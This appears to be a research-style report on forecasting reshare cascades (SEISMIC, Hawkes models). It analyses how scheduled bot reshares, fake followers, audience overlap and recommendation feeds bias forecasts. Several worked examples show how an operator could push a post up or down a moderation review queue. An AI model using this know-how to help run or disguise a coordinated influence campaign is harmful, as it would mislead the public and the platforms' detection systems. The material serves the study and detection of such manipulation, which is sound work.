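A forecaster who predicts three times the actual number of reshares for every post still ranks the posts correctly. Errors that affect all posts alike, such as those from an outdated memory kernel, partly cancel in a ranking.

Errors that differ from post to post also affect a ranking less, because cascades vary so much in size. Suppose each forecast is independently off by a typical factor of three, with errors normally distributed on a log scale. If one post will get ten times as many reshares as another, the forecaster will put them in the wrong order only about 7% of the time, compared with 33% if it will get twice as many. A ranking can therefore separate a breakout post from an ordinary one much more reliably than it can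 order two moderately successful posts.

In Gupta and colleagues' test, the rank correlation between predicted and actual growth was 0.55, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is a random one. Forecasts with that correlation would pick the faster-growing of two random cascades about 69% of the time, if the data are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale. SEISMIC's list was more useful for finding the top cascades, but it needed 500 entries to include 82 of the top 100.

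The errors cancel only if they are unrelated to who runs the post. If an operator adds reshares to one post in the queue, only that post moves up.

### How rarity affects alerts

In Martin and colleagues' data, fewer than 3% of tweets were retweeted by ten or more users. Most forecasting tests leave out small cascades. Zhao and colleagues required 50 retweets, Cheng and colleagues required five reshares, and Zhu and colleagues required more than five. A platform that screens every new post has to include small cascades, so an alert means something different there than it does in these tests.

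Suppose that ten of 10,000 new posts will break out. A detector that catches 80% of the breakouts and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other posts would flag eight breakouts and about 100 ordinary posts, so only about 7% of its alerts would be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, closer to Cheng and colleagues' results on evenly balanced cases, there would be about 2,000 alerts and only 0.4% would be correct. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem, because a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.9% of the posts correctly.

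An alert that is correct 7% of the time can still be useful. Reviewers would read 108 posts instead of 10,000 and find eight of the ten breakouts, while a random sample of 108 posts would have only about a 10% chance of containing even one. But the alert would be a poor basis for removing posts automatically, because 93% of the removed posts would not have spread widely.

Waiting until posts have 100 reshares makes alerts more reliable. If sizes follow the pattern in Cheng and colleagues' data, about one in ten of these posts will go on to reach 1,000. Among 1,000 such posts, a detector with the original error rates would flag 80 of the 100 that reach 1,000 reshares and nine that don't, so 90% of its alerts would be correct. But on a fast platform, much of a post's audience has already seen it by the time it has 100 reshares.

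## What goes wrong when resharers have no interest in the post?

Forecasters who use cascade models estimate how much a post interests people from its early reshares, and assume that later viewers will respond in the same way. A directed account reshares whatever its operator chooses, whether or not the post is interesting, so its reshares provide no information about how later viewers will respond.

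Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a post's infectiousness, the chance that a person who sees it will reshare it, is 1% or 5%. An organic reshare is five times as likely at 5%, so it is evidence for the higher value. An account directed to reshare the post will do so at either value, so its reshare is evidence for neither. The basic models count both kinds of reshare the same way, so a few dozen directed accounts can make them forecast explosive growth for a fading post.

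### Bots in the audience

Bot reshares inflate the estimated infectiousness in an independent cascade model with one probability for all links. Suppose 1,000 people see a post and ten reshare it, so the infectiousness is 1%. Fifty bots follow the author too, and all of them reshare the post. The pooled estimate is then 60 reshares from 1,050 exposed accounts, or 5.7%. If every resharer has 50 followers, the estimated branching number rises from 0.5 to 2.9.

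The 60 resharers have 3,000 followers between them. If those followers are ordinary people, they will produce about 30 reshares in the next generation and about 60 over the rest of the cascade. The pooled model predicts 171 in the next generation and more in each generation after that.

The operator has only 50 bots, and all of them have already reshared the post. The pooled rate would be correct only if bots made up nearly 5% of every later audience too.

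### Sixty scheduled reshares

The same thing happens in SEISMIC. In the earlier worked example, a post had 100 reshares after an hour, with 20,000 effective exposures and another 20,000 still to take effect. Resharers averaged 100 followers, and the uncorrected forecast was 300 reshares. Now suppose an operator added 60 scheduled reshares during that hour, from accounts with 20 followers each, and half of those followers count as effective exposures.

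1. The model sees 160 reshares from 20,600 effective exposures, so its estimate of infectiousness rises from 0.5% to 0.78%.
2. The branching number rises from 0.5 to 0.78.
3. The 20,600 exposures still to take effect should produce 160 reshares directly.
4. Each of those starts a branch with an expected size of about 4.5, which makes 716 further reshares.
5. The forecast is 160 + 716 = 876.

If the scheduled reshares have no effect on people, the organic part of the cascade still ends at 300 and the total is 360. The total would be slightly higher if the bots' 1,200 followers included real people. The table repeats the calculation for larger numbers of bots, with and without SEISMIC's correction factors for a one-hour-old post. The "expected" columns add the scheduled reshares to the forecast for the same post without bots.

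| Scheduled reshares | Estimated infectiousness | Uncorrected forecast | Expected if interest is unchanged | Corrected forecast | Expected if interest is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 300 | 300 | 162 | 162 |
| 60 | 0.78% | 876 | 360 | 266 | 222 |
| 100 | 0.95% | 4,400 | 400 | 339 | 262 |
| 120 | 1.04% | None (supercritical) | 420 | 376 | 282 |

The uncorrected model classifies the cascade as supercritical once there are 112 scheduled reshares. IntelEye's AI agents had about nine times that many working accounts, according to its co-founder.

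The correction factors reduce the error but do not remove it. With 60 scheduled reshares, the corrected forecast is 266 when it should be 222. Both totals include the 160 reshares that have already happened, which makes the error look small. The model predicts 106 further reshares instead of 62, which is 70% too many. The factors depend only on a post's age, so they do not correct for the bots on a particular post. In a review queue, the post with the bots would rank above an ordinary post with a corrected forecast of 250, although people will reshare the ordinary post more.

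The bots' small followings make the error worse. In the example, one organic reshare requires 200 effective exposures, while each scheduled reshare adds only ten. A bot with 400 followers would leave the estimated infectiousness unchanged, and one with more would lower it, although those followers may be fake too. The table keeps the average following at 100, but if the forecaster recalculated it from the 160 observed resharers, it would fall to 70. That would reduce the uncorrected forecast with 60 bots from 876 to about 510.

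### Timers and reaction times

The effect of a scheduled reshare also depends on when it arrives. Under SEISMIC's memory kernel, the author's followers react at only about a twentieth of their initial rate an hour after a post goes up. If a timer keeps releasing one reshare a minute while the expected reaction rate falls, the model's estimate of infectiousness has to rise to fit the data. If nearly all exposures came from the author's own followers, the estimate would have to rise about twentyfold over the hour.

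An immediate burst of reshares distorts the earliest forecasts because only about 4% of followers' reactions fall in the first minute. For an author with 30,000 followers, that makes about 1,130 effective exposures, so 50 reshares in the first minute imply an infectiousness of 4.4%. The same 50 reshares spread over an hour imply 0.3%. Both estimates leave out the resharers' own followers.

SEISMIC gives recent reshares more weight, so an early burst distorts its estimate less and a late burst distorts it more. Suppose 30 of the 100 organic reshares arrived evenly over the second half hour, the only part the model still counts. Their average weight is one half, so they count as 15. If the operator's 60 reshares are spread over the same half hour, they count as 30. The estimated infectiousness triples from 0.5% to 1.5%, well past the critical threshold, whereas the unweighted calculation gave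 0.78%.

If the operator then stops, the error fades, because Zhao and colleagues designed the window to cover the most recent half of the post's life. When the post is 90 minutes old, the window starts at minute 45, and the scheduled reshares still inside it have a combined weight of five. At two hours, the window starts at minute 60 and contains none of them. In general, a burst stops affecting the estimate when the post is twice as old as it was when the burst ended.

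In the meantime, the forecaster sees infectiousness fall sharply and might conclude that the public has lost interest, although its interest never changed. The recovery may also come too late, because by then much of a tweet's audience has usually seen it.

Models that assume constant infectiousness recover more slowly because they average over the whole history, which can be misleading. For example, Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, fitted a Hawkes model to 135 cases of MERS, a respiratory disease, in South Korea in 2015. The model with a constant branching number estimated it at 1.77, which suggests an outbreak still growing. When Sornette let the number change over time, the first patient had infected about 27 others, while patients who fell ill from May 28 onwards had infected about 0.05 each. The early burst had kept the average above one after transmission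 had almost stopped.

### Outside bursts that look like self-excitation

These errors reflect a general weakness of Hawkes models. If the outside rate of events is fixed, the model can fit a cluster only by treating later events as triggered by earlier ones. A burst with an outside cause therefore tends to push the estimated branching number up towards one.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, measured this bias with simulated events designed to resemble financial trading. They joined two series that both had a branching number of 0.5 but different outside rates, and fitted one model to the combined series. The estimated branching number was 0.9 when the outside rates differed by 40%, and 1 when they differed by 60%.

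They found the same bias in simulations of independent events, with a constant rate within each day that matched that day's activity in a real futures market. The true branching number was zero, but the estimates stayed around one for almost the whole period from 1998 to 2012. A standard check of the model's fit did not reveal the problem. A Hawkes model can therefore misidentify the cause of a coordinated campaign's activity even when it fits that activity well.

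Two of their other experiments resemble the behaviour of scheduled accounts:

- **Batches.** Filimonov and Sornette grouped independent events into one-second packets and then scattered each packet over a much shorter time. The estimated branching number was about 0.86 instead of zero. An operator who triggers many accounts at once produces similar clusters.
- **Pauses.** They took a series with a branching number of 0.7 and replaced 1% of the gaps between events with gaps twice as long as the longest original one. With a power-law kernel, the estimate rose to about 0.98. With an exponential kernel, it barely changed. Accounts that work in shifts leave long gaps like these, and SEISMIC uses a power-law kernel.

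These results come from long series of events, in models that included an outside rate. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024), a study of online conversation, also warns against assuming that the outside rate is constant. Reshare models usually have no outside rate at all, so they attribute every reshare to triggering. In the simplest Hawkes model, which ignores follower counts, the estimated branching number for a finished cascade is the number of reshares divided by the number of posts, including the original. For 160 reshares, that is 160 / 161, or 0.994, however many of them the operator supplied.

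The total rate of activity cannot show whether a surge came from outside because, as Sornette points out, different combinations of outside events and triggering can produce the same rate over time. The delays between events give some information about which events were triggered, since triggered events follow earlier ones according to the memory kernel and outside events do not, but using the delays requires the right kernel. In one test, the outside rate temporarily rose fivefold while the true branching number stayed at 0.65. A model that could account for the surge only through triggering estimated the branching number at 0.96 during the surge in a typical run.

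With the correct memory length, Sornette's method wrongly classified such surges as supercritical in 4% of simulations. With a memory twice the true length, the error rate was 34%, because the method attributed outside events to earlier events that had not caused them. If people now react faster than they did in 2011, the year SEISMIC's kernel data come from, the model may be more likely to misclassify a scheduled burst as contagion.

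An estimate close to one is also ambiguous when no operator is involved. Sornette simulated a process whose branching number rose briefly from 0.65 to 1.35, a real burst of contagion. A model that assumed a constant branching number gave a median estimate of 0.96, the same as in the example of the outside surge.

The bias can also be downward. Wang, Madugula and Thavamani's university course paper, *Stochastics of News Article Propagation* (2026), modelled 2,702 news articles about the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, 489 of them from the first day. A Hawkes model with a constant outside rate gave a branching number of 0.61, and adding a separate term for the initial shock raised it to 0.72. The first model attributed 11.5 articles a day to a steady outside source for three months. With the shock term, that fell to about two a day, so the model attributed more of the later coverage to earlier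 articles. This error cannot occur in a reshare model with no outside rate, because the model has no steady source to which it could assign reshares.

### Can bought reshares create real interest?

There is a good argument that scheduled reshares help predict how far a post will spread, because they can cause organic reshares. People may pay more attention to a post that looks popular, and a burst of activity can put it on a trending list or in front of someone with a large following. If the operator's reshares do cause organic ones, removing them from the calculation would make the forecast too low.

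The basic models in effect assume that the bots always influence people just enough to make the forecast correct. In the example with 60 scheduled reshares, the forecast of 876 would be right if the apparent popularity had made people about 55% more likely to reshare the post, raising infectiousness from 0.5% to 0.78%. If it had made them only 10% more likely, the total would be about 400.

A reshare by a prominent account could make up much of the difference without any change in infectiousness. If an account with 40,000 followers reshared the post, those followers would produce about 200 reshares directly and 400 in total, bringing the final count to about 760. The forecast of 876 would then look fairly accurate, but only by luck, since the model had no information about that account's reshare. Zhao and colleagues note that the car maker Chevrolet's account retweeted the joke about Gaddafi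 and Justin Bieber about half an hour after it appeared, which may have helped to keep it popular.

Outside attention and real interest can also rise together. *Virality detection and control strategies in rumor models* (2025) examines Twitter activity around the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. Media coverage brought new users into the conversation, and the timing of the tweets suggested that the news was also spreading more intensely among users. The volume of activity alone could not separate the two effects. But many people cared about this news, so the example provides little evidence about whether bots can create interest in a dull post. In their paper on HawkesRank, a method for ranking accounts or web pages by their activity, Sornette, Luo and Lera (2026) warn that outside attention can reflect either lasting value or a brief surge of visibility from advertising and other promotion.

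*The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, by Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), is the largest of these studies to look at bots directly. The researchers collected nearly 14 million tweets from May 2016 to March 2017 linking to about 390,000 articles from 120 websites that fact-checkers and news organisations considered unreliable. They used Botometer, a machine-learning system that scores how automated an account appears, and counted accounts scoring above 0.5 as likely bots.

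Shao and colleagues examined a random sample of 915 accounts that had shared articles from low-credibility sources. Only 6% were likely bots, but they had posted 31% of the sample's tweets linking to such articles. Among the most active spreaders, 33% were likely bots. For the 1,000 most viral articles, likely bots were especially common in the first few seconds after an article appeared on Twitter. If the same holds for reshares of a single post, directed accounts make up the largest proportion of resharers when a forecaster has the least data. But Shao and colleagues combined all tweets that linked to an article, so they did not measure the first seconds of individual cascades.

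Two findings by Shao and colleagues suggest that bots influence people. People did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted articles posted by likely bots as much as those posted by other people. Across articles, the number of tweets by people also grew faster than the number by bots. The researchers interpret this faster growth as amplification because they did not see it for articles from fact-checking sites.

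This evidence is only a correlation. Bots may choose stories that are already likely to spread. An operator also has a limited number of accounts, so people would come to outnumber bots in the biggest cascades even if the bots had no influence. Because the analysis of the first seconds covers only stories that went viral, it cannot show how often early support from bots fails. A stronger test would boost some posts at random and compare them with similar posts left alone.

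In *Not the Bots You Are Looking For*, Boichak, Hemsley and colleagues (2021) studied retweets of candidates' tweets in the 2016 US presidential election and the 2017 German federal election, using a sample of 100 tweets and their retweets from each. Orchestrated retweeting raised the number of retweets but mostly failed to bring the messages to new audiences, which the researchers judged partly by whether candidates gained followers. Bots may add less for prominent politicians, who already have large audiences, than for an unknown account. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that bought reshares lead to organic ones.

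The two studies also differ in how they interpret Botometer's scores. Boichak and colleagues argue that some of the accounts it classifies as bots may be people, such as trolls whose accounts are new or behave suspiciously. Even a small error rate matters when bots are rare. If Botometer catches 80% of bots, wrongly flags 3% of people, and flags 6% of a sample overall, about half of the flagged accounts belong to people.

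Forecasting also depends on whether accounts reshared out of interest or under direction, which automation scores don't measure. A paid worker who reshares by hand may get a low score even though those reshares aren't evidence of the post's appeal, and a fan who reshares organically may get a high score for tweeting hundreds of times a day. The 6% figure could therefore overestimate or underestimate the share of accounts acting under direction.

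## What goes wrong when the assumed network is not the real audience?

Cascade models lack data on who saw a post, so they treat the followers of its author and resharers as the audience. Operators can supply fake followers, which can make a forecast too high. Platforms also now show many posts to people who follow none of the accounts involved, which can make it too low.

Four assumptions connect follower counts to a forecast:

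- Posts travel along the follower graph and by no other route.
- Every follower is a person who might see the post.
- Resharers' audiences barely overlap, so each reshare reaches new people.
- Each exposure acts independently, so seeing a post from a third account has the same effect as seeing it from the first.

### Fake followers

The standard SEISMIC example had 100 reshares after an hour and 40,000 follower exposures, half of which counted as effective. The uncorrected forecast was 300 reshares. Suppose an operator adds ten reshares from accounts with 5,000 fake followers each, about 40 minutes before the forecast. Half of those added exposures count as effective by the time of the forecast.

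1. Total exposures rise to 90,000 and effective exposures to 45,000.
2. The model divides 110 reshares by 45,000, so its estimate of infectiousness falls from 0.5% to 0.24%.
3. With an average following of 100, the branching number falls from 0.5 to 0.24.
4. The other 45,000 exposures should produce 110 reshares directly, and each starts a branch with an expected size of 1.32.
5. The forecast is 110 + 146 = 256.

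The true expected total is 310, with 300 from the organic part of the cascade and ten added by the operator. Scheduled reshares from accounts with few followers raise a forecast, but here the fake followers lower it by making the post seem less likely to be reshared. An operator could use this to move a post down a review queue.

The direction of the error depends on when the amplifiers act and on how the forecaster sets the average following.

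| Case | Estimated infectiousness | Branching number | Forecast | True expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No amplifiers | 0.50% | 0.50 | 300 | 300 |
| Ten amplifiers, 40 minutes ago | 0.24% | 0.24 | 256 | 310 |
| Ten amplifiers, 5 minutes ago | 0.37% | 0.37 | 470 | 310 |
| Ten amplifiers, 40 minutes ago, with the average following recalculated | 0.24% | 1.33 | None (supercritical) | 310 |

Five minutes after a reshare, the model counts only 19% of its exposures as effective. The fake followers then have little effect on the estimate of infectiousness, but the model still predicts reshares from the 40,500 of them who have supposedly yet to react. In the last row, the forecaster recalculates the average follower count from the 110 observed resharers. This raises the average from 100 to 545, enough to make the cascade look explosive.

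SEISMIC's correction factors nearly remove the error for the older reshares, giving 175 where the corrected expectation is 172. They reduce the error much less for the recent reshares, so the model predicts 137 further reshares when there should be about 62. These figures leave out the extra weight that SEISMIC gives to recent activity.

### Overlapping audiences

An operator can also inflate follower counts by making accounts follow one another. If 100 accounts do this, each gains 99 followers. If each account then reshares a post once, the model's count rises by 9,900 exposures, all of them within the group.

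Overlap distorts forecasts for real communities too. If everyone who follows the 100 resharers in the standard example already follows the author, the post has reached 30,000 people instead of 40,000. If half of them have had time to react, infectiousness is 100 / 15,000, or 0.67%, and the other half will produce 100 more reshares. Those reshares reach nobody new, so the branching number is zero and the expected total is 200, compared with 300 in the standard calculation.

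SEISMIC's formula would handle overlapping audiences correctly if the forecaster counted only newly exposed followers, but Zhao and colleagues had only follower counts, not follower lists. The factor they used instead, *γ*, cannot distinguish a post that circulates in one tight group from one that passes between strangers.

Follower data has since become harder to get. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) describes an experiment with four ads on X that encouraged people to follow health-information accounts. Restrictions on X's API, which outside software uses to request data, kept the researchers from learning how many people did so. They had to use clicks as an upper limit, and people clicked 1.04% of the times the ads appeared.

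Some researchers infer the network from behaviour instead. Pacuk and colleagues used a graph of retweets, mentions and replies, partly because no up-to-date follower graph was available. They also argued that these interactions reveal people's interests better than follower lists. That may be true of ordinary users, but in such a graph a ring of accounts that reshare one another on instruction would look like a close community of enthusiasts.

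### Repeated exposure

Under complex contagion, a person becomes likely to act only after seeing something from several sources. Coordinated accounts that share an audience might then succeed where the same number of scattered accounts would fail.

Suppose 20 accounts with 500 followers each reshare a post. If their audiences are separate, 10,000 people see it once, but if their audiences are identical, 500 people see it 20 times. The table shows how many of these followers would reshare it under two invented rules.

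| Rule | 10,000 people see it once | 500 people see it 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: a 0.5% chance per exposure | 50 | 48 |
| Complex: a 0.1% chance in all with one or two sources, 20% with three or more | 10 | 100 |

The arrangement hardly matters under the independent rule, but under the complex rule the shared audience produces ten times as many reshares. A follower-based model counts 10,000 exposures either way, so it would estimate an infectiousness of 1% from the shared audience's 100 reshares. Someone outside the group who sees the post once has only a 0.1% chance of resharing it, so the forecast for wider spread would be far too high. The post might still do well again if it then reached another close-knit group.

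Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues tested for complex contagion with their own Twitter bots in *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media* (2017). They used 39 coordinated bots, which together had about 25,000 followers, to promote hashtags with friendly messages, such as encouragement to get a flu shot. Choosing what the bots posted reduced a problem with ordinary data, where two people may use the same hashtag because they have similar tastes. A model in which the chance of adoption rose once the number of sources passed a threshold described the followers' behaviour better than one in which each exposure had an independent effect.

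The experiment supports the idea that coordinated accounts can reinforce one another. But sharing friendly hashtags carries little social risk, so forecasters can't use the result to set a threshold for political falsehoods.

Later observational evidence is mixed. In *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions*, Tschofenig, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) followed 7,416 Twitter users during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They recorded when each user first publicly endorsed each of 15 conspiracy theories, and how many of the user's network neighbours had shared that theory in the previous 14 days. For a user's first conspiracy theory, the effect of additional neighbours soon levelled off. For later theories it kept growing, and users with four or more such neighbours adopted them at almost twice the rate of users with one.

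Tschofenig and colleagues see the steady rise in later adoptions as the pattern complex contagion should produce. The size of the rise is less convincing because it does not require a threshold. Four neighbours acting independently would make adoption roughly four times as likely as one would, which is more than the observed doubling. Users may also have missed some of their neighbours' posts, which would weaken the measured effect. All the users entered the sample through two conspiracy hashtags, so the general public may respond differently.

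A forecaster has reason to doubt that exposures are independent, but no reliable rule to replace that assumption. The effect of a tenth reshare from the same cluster may depend on whether the people who see it already share similar claims.

### Recommendation feeds

A recommendation feed chooses posts for each user from a large pool, which can include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how this works in the code that X published in 2025. For each visit to the default For You feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and about 35 other sources supply posts from accounts they don't. For each post, a machine-learning model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement by the user, such as likes and replies. The post's score is the weighted sum of these probabilities.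 Under the default settings, a post from an account the user doesn't follow loses a quarter of its score.

Several studies measured how much of what users see or act on comes from outside their network:

- **X.** Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, collected 9.8 million posts from the For You feeds of 120 test accounts around the 2024 US election. Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025), in *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, saved the first page of the feed every half hour for two accounts that followed 64 German politicians.
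- **Facebook.** Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) covers US views in the main feed, without advertisements.
- **TikTok.** *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared the videos people watched with the lists of accounts they followed.
- **Bluesky.** Failla, Mesina and Rossetti (2026), in *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky*, analysed 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes. Bluesky's default feed shows posts from followed accounts in reverse chronological order.

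| Platform and period | Share from outside the user's network |
|---|---|
| X, October–November 2024 | 56–62% of posts, or 100% for accounts that followed nobody |
| X, January 2025 | 80% of posts |
| Facebook, April–June 2026 | 36.6% of views |
| TikTok, published 2025 | More than 85% of videos, for three-quarters of users |
| Bluesky, February–September 2023 | 25.5% of interactions |

The rows are not directly comparable. The Bluesky figure covers only posts that people interacted with, and it excludes another 12.2% of interactions that involved posts a followed account had already reposted. Facebook counts friends, followed pages and joined groups as part of a user's network. Facebook's share has grown quickly from 10.7% in late 2021, according to The Cryptonomist.

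Reshares also appear to bring fewer views than they once did. In the 2016 Twitter logs that Rotabi and colleagues studied, 27% of timeline views came through a single reshare. In Ye and colleagues' later data, retweets made up only 2% to 3% of the feeds of test accounts that followed someone. Those accounts followed only news outlets and political figures and never interacted with posts, so real users may see more retweets. Still, the follower-to-follower chain that both models describe may now account for a small part of a post's audience on X.

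A forecast of reshares can still be accurate when the platform recommends a post to non-followers. If recommendations add one non-follower for every follower throughout the post's life, the model counts half the true exposures and estimates twice the true infectiousness, and the two errors cancel. The forecast goes wrong when the proportion changes. In the standard example, suppose the platform starts recommending the post just after the one-hour forecast, and 50,000 non-followers see it. At an infectiousness of 0.5%, they produce 250 reshares directly and 500 once later generations are included. The final count is 800 instead of 300, and the follower data contained no sign of the change.

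A forecaster cannot use the averages in the table to predict when this will happen, because they describe feeds, and recommendations may account for anywhere from none to nearly all of a particular post's views. According to *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026), a TikTok post's reach is only loosely related to its author's follower count.

Engagement influences which posts a feed recommends, and reshares may not be the most important kind. Prama and colleagues examined which of 46,697 tweets appeared in their test accounts' feeds. The numbers of likes and quotes were the strongest predictors, while the number of retweets had no clear relationship with appearances. Likes and retweets tend to rise together, so their effects are hard to separate, and the whole model explained only 7% of the variation. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2023 analysis of documentation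 that Twitter released, in which one reply counted as much as 27 likes. If an operator's accounts get a post recommended by liking and replying to it, a reshare model's data won't include those likes and replies. Facebook's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021) warned that the content with the most engagement is not necessarily what most people see.

Operators may be able to buy distribution more directly. In 2023, if an author paid for a blue checkmark, X's code multiplied the scores of their posts by four for followers and by two for other users. Bekavac and Mayer found no such multiplier in the active code of the 2025 release. The ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status, but they could not tell how much weight the model gives it.

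Feeds can also end a post's spread earlier than a follower-based model predicts. The 2025 code removes every post more than 48 hours old before ranking the For You feed. SEISMIC's memory kernel places about 17% of each follower's chance of resharing after 48 hours with the exponent printed in the original paper, or 19% with the one in the later software. People can still find an older post on the author's page, but a reaction-time curve from 2011 probably doesn't describe how they do so.

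### What outside researchers can see

Researchers often have incomplete records of the reshares as well as the audience. Besides the 1% sample of public tweets, Twitter offered a feed filtered by search terms. Kong and colleagues note that this feed limited the number of tweets returned for popular searches, so the gaps were likely to be largest for the topics that spread most.

A forecaster can use the running totals attached to retweets to work out how many are missing from a sample, but not who made them or how many followers those accounts had. In the standard example, a 1% sample would contain about one of the 100 resharers. A forecaster who knew the total number of reshares but counted only the followers of that resharer and the author would find 30,100 exposures instead of 40,000. If half of the exposures had taken effect, the forecast would be about 400 reshares instead of 300. Assigning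 100 followers to each missing account would correct the error if those accounts were typical, but not if they were amplifiers with 20 followers or with 5,000 fake ones.

Account removals also leave gaps in the data. Kong and colleagues explain that Twitter gave researchers the tweets of accounts it linked to state-backed operations, but withheld ordinary users' activity for privacy reasons. Those datasets therefore don't show which members of the public reshared the operators' posts. Data that researchers collect after a takedown can include the public's reshares but lack the operators'. A model trained on these incomplete cascades then has to forecast new ones in which the operators' accounts are still resharing posts.

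Researchers' access to data in 2026 depends heavily on the platform. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request non-public data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, if they need it to study systemic risks such as harm to elections. Bekavac and Mayer report that the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for three breaches of the act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data. Earlier that year, access limits prevented Prama and colleagues from collecting all the posts of 23 of the 505 accounts they studied.

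In August 2026, X released a larger version of its ranking code, including the weights for different kinds of engagement, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X said that outsiders could run some of the ranking systems. That should help researchers study which posts the system favours, but to forecast one post's audience they would also need data about the people using X at that moment and the other posts competing for their attention. Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders also cannot confirm that a platform runs the code it publishes.

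The 2026 TikTok audit recorded public counters, including plays, likes, comments and shares, every hour for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts. But a rise in plays may mean that TikTok showed the video to more people or that viewers responded better to it, and only TikTok's own logs can separate the two.

Bluesky is the most open of these platforms. Failla and colleagues could reconstruct who followed whom at the time of each interaction, so a forecaster could count newly exposed followers, as Zhao and colleagues' derivation requires. About 81% of the interactions were with authors at most two follower links away, compared with 22% in a random network with similar follower counts. That makes Bluesky a good place to test follower-based forecasts, though this data comes from the platform's first months. The number of people exposed is still an estimate, because reading a post without interacting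 leaves no public trace.

To replace that estimate with a measurement, a forecaster would need separate counts of the people who saw each post in its first hour through its author, through reshares and through recommendations. In 2016, Rotabi and colleagues could separate direct views from views through reshares because they had Twitter's internal logs. Vetted researchers could now ask large platforms for similar counts under the Digital Services Act.

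## Can forecasts for single posts be added up to a campaign's reach?

A forecaster can add up the reshare forecasts for a campaign's posts, but the total is unreliable because it often depends on one or two posts that nobody can identify in advance. Forecasts of reach can't be added up this way, because the same person may see many of the posts and would be counted each time. The campaign's total reshares and reach also depend on how much more the operator publishes.

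The campaign is still the more useful unit when text and video cost almost nothing to produce. An operator with a language model can give every account its own version of a claim, so how far any one version spreads matters little. Chung and colleagues describe the result as a "swarm" of items that share a meaning but differ in style. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives an example linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. Someone used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments, and accounts that seemed to be in different parts of the world posted them on X and Telegram. *IO Factory* (2026), which simulates AI-run campaigns on an artificial platform, therefore measures campaigns from start to finish instead of measuring single posts.

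*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) examined 673,127 posts on Moltbook, a Reddit-style site where AI agents do all the posting. Political propaganda made up 1% of posts. A small group of agents produced most of it, sometimes repeating similar narratives in the same community or in others. The site has no human audience, so the data don't show how people respond to this repetition.

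### Twenty versions of one claim

Suppose the operator behind the hospital post publishes 20 versions through 20 accounts, and each gets ten reshares, for a total of 200. Zhao and colleagues tested SEISMIC on tweets with at least 50 reshares, so its published accuracy figures don't apply to any of these versions. A reviewer who ranks single posts will see 20 minor ones, although the claim has spread as far as one post with 200 reshares.

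Small counts also make each forecast noisier. An estimate of infectiousness based on ten reshares has a standard error of about 32% from chance alone, compared with 7% for one based on 200. These errors don't cancel when the forecasts are added up, because overestimating infectiousness raises the uncorrected SEISMIC forecast more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

Suppose each of 20 versions has a tenth of the exposures in the standard example, with 2,000 effective exposures and 2,000 still to take effect. Infectiousness is 0.5% and resharers average 100 followers, so each version should get 20 further reshares, for a total of 400. A version that happens to start with 15 reshares gets a forecast of 60 more, while one that starts with five gets a forecast of seven. The average forecast is about 27, so the sum is about 530, a third too high. There is also a 7% chance that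 at least one version starts with 20 or more reshares and so looks supercritical, in which case the sum has no finite value.

Pooling the versions solves this problem. The forecaster divides 200 reshares by 40,000 effective exposures, which gives an infectiousness of 0.5% and a forecast close to 400. But pooling assumes that all the versions are equally infectious. If half have an infectiousness of 0.2% and half 0.8%, they will still have about 200 early reshares in total, but the expected number of further reshares is 850, with 800 coming from the more infectious half. A common compromise is to move each version's estimate part of the way towards the group average, and to move it further when the version has few reshares.

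### Which posts belong together?

Before combining forecasts, the forecaster has to decide which posts make the same claim. Hashtags and keywords are poor guides. Tschofenig and colleagues point out that people express one conspiracy theory in many different words, and use the same words to endorse, reject or mock it. The researchers trained language models to recognise endorsement specifically.

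Gerard, Blas and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Narrative Prediction*, describe a fuller procedure, which they used on posts from X, TikTok, Truth Social and Telegram:

1. A language model reduces each post to its core claim, removing slang and other marks of the platform. Before this step, a classifier could tell which of the four platforms a post came from 67% of the time. Afterwards it managed 26%, about the same as guessing.
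2. A second model turns each claim into a list of numbers, so that claims with similar meanings lie close together.
3. Software puts each claim in an existing group if it lies within a set distance of that group's centre, and starts a new group if it doesn't.

The distance setting determines what counts as the same narrative. At the setting the researchers chose, human checkers agreed that 91.5% of pairs from the same group discussed the same narrative. A stricter setting raised this to 94.5%, and the loosest one they tried lowered it to 84%. The checkers saw only pairs the software had grouped together, so the test measures wrong merges but cannot detect narratives split across several groups.

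An error rate of 8.5% on pairs is consistent with about 4% of the posts in each group belonging to other stories, or roughly one post in a group of 21. If that post is a news report with 2,000 reshares, it raises the hospital claim's total from 200 to 2,200. If the software instead splits the claim's 20 versions into four groups of five, each group has only 50 reshares and the claim drops down the review queue.

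Posts from influence operations may be harder to group than other posts. Tian and colleagues used IC-Mamba, their engagement-forecasting model, to sort posts on four misinformation themes by opinion, with F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.75. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model mislabels items or misses them. On the 41 suspected accounts' posts, which experts had sorted into nine narratives, IC-Mamba scored 0.51. A language model that used only text scored 0.11 on the same posts, no better than random guessing.

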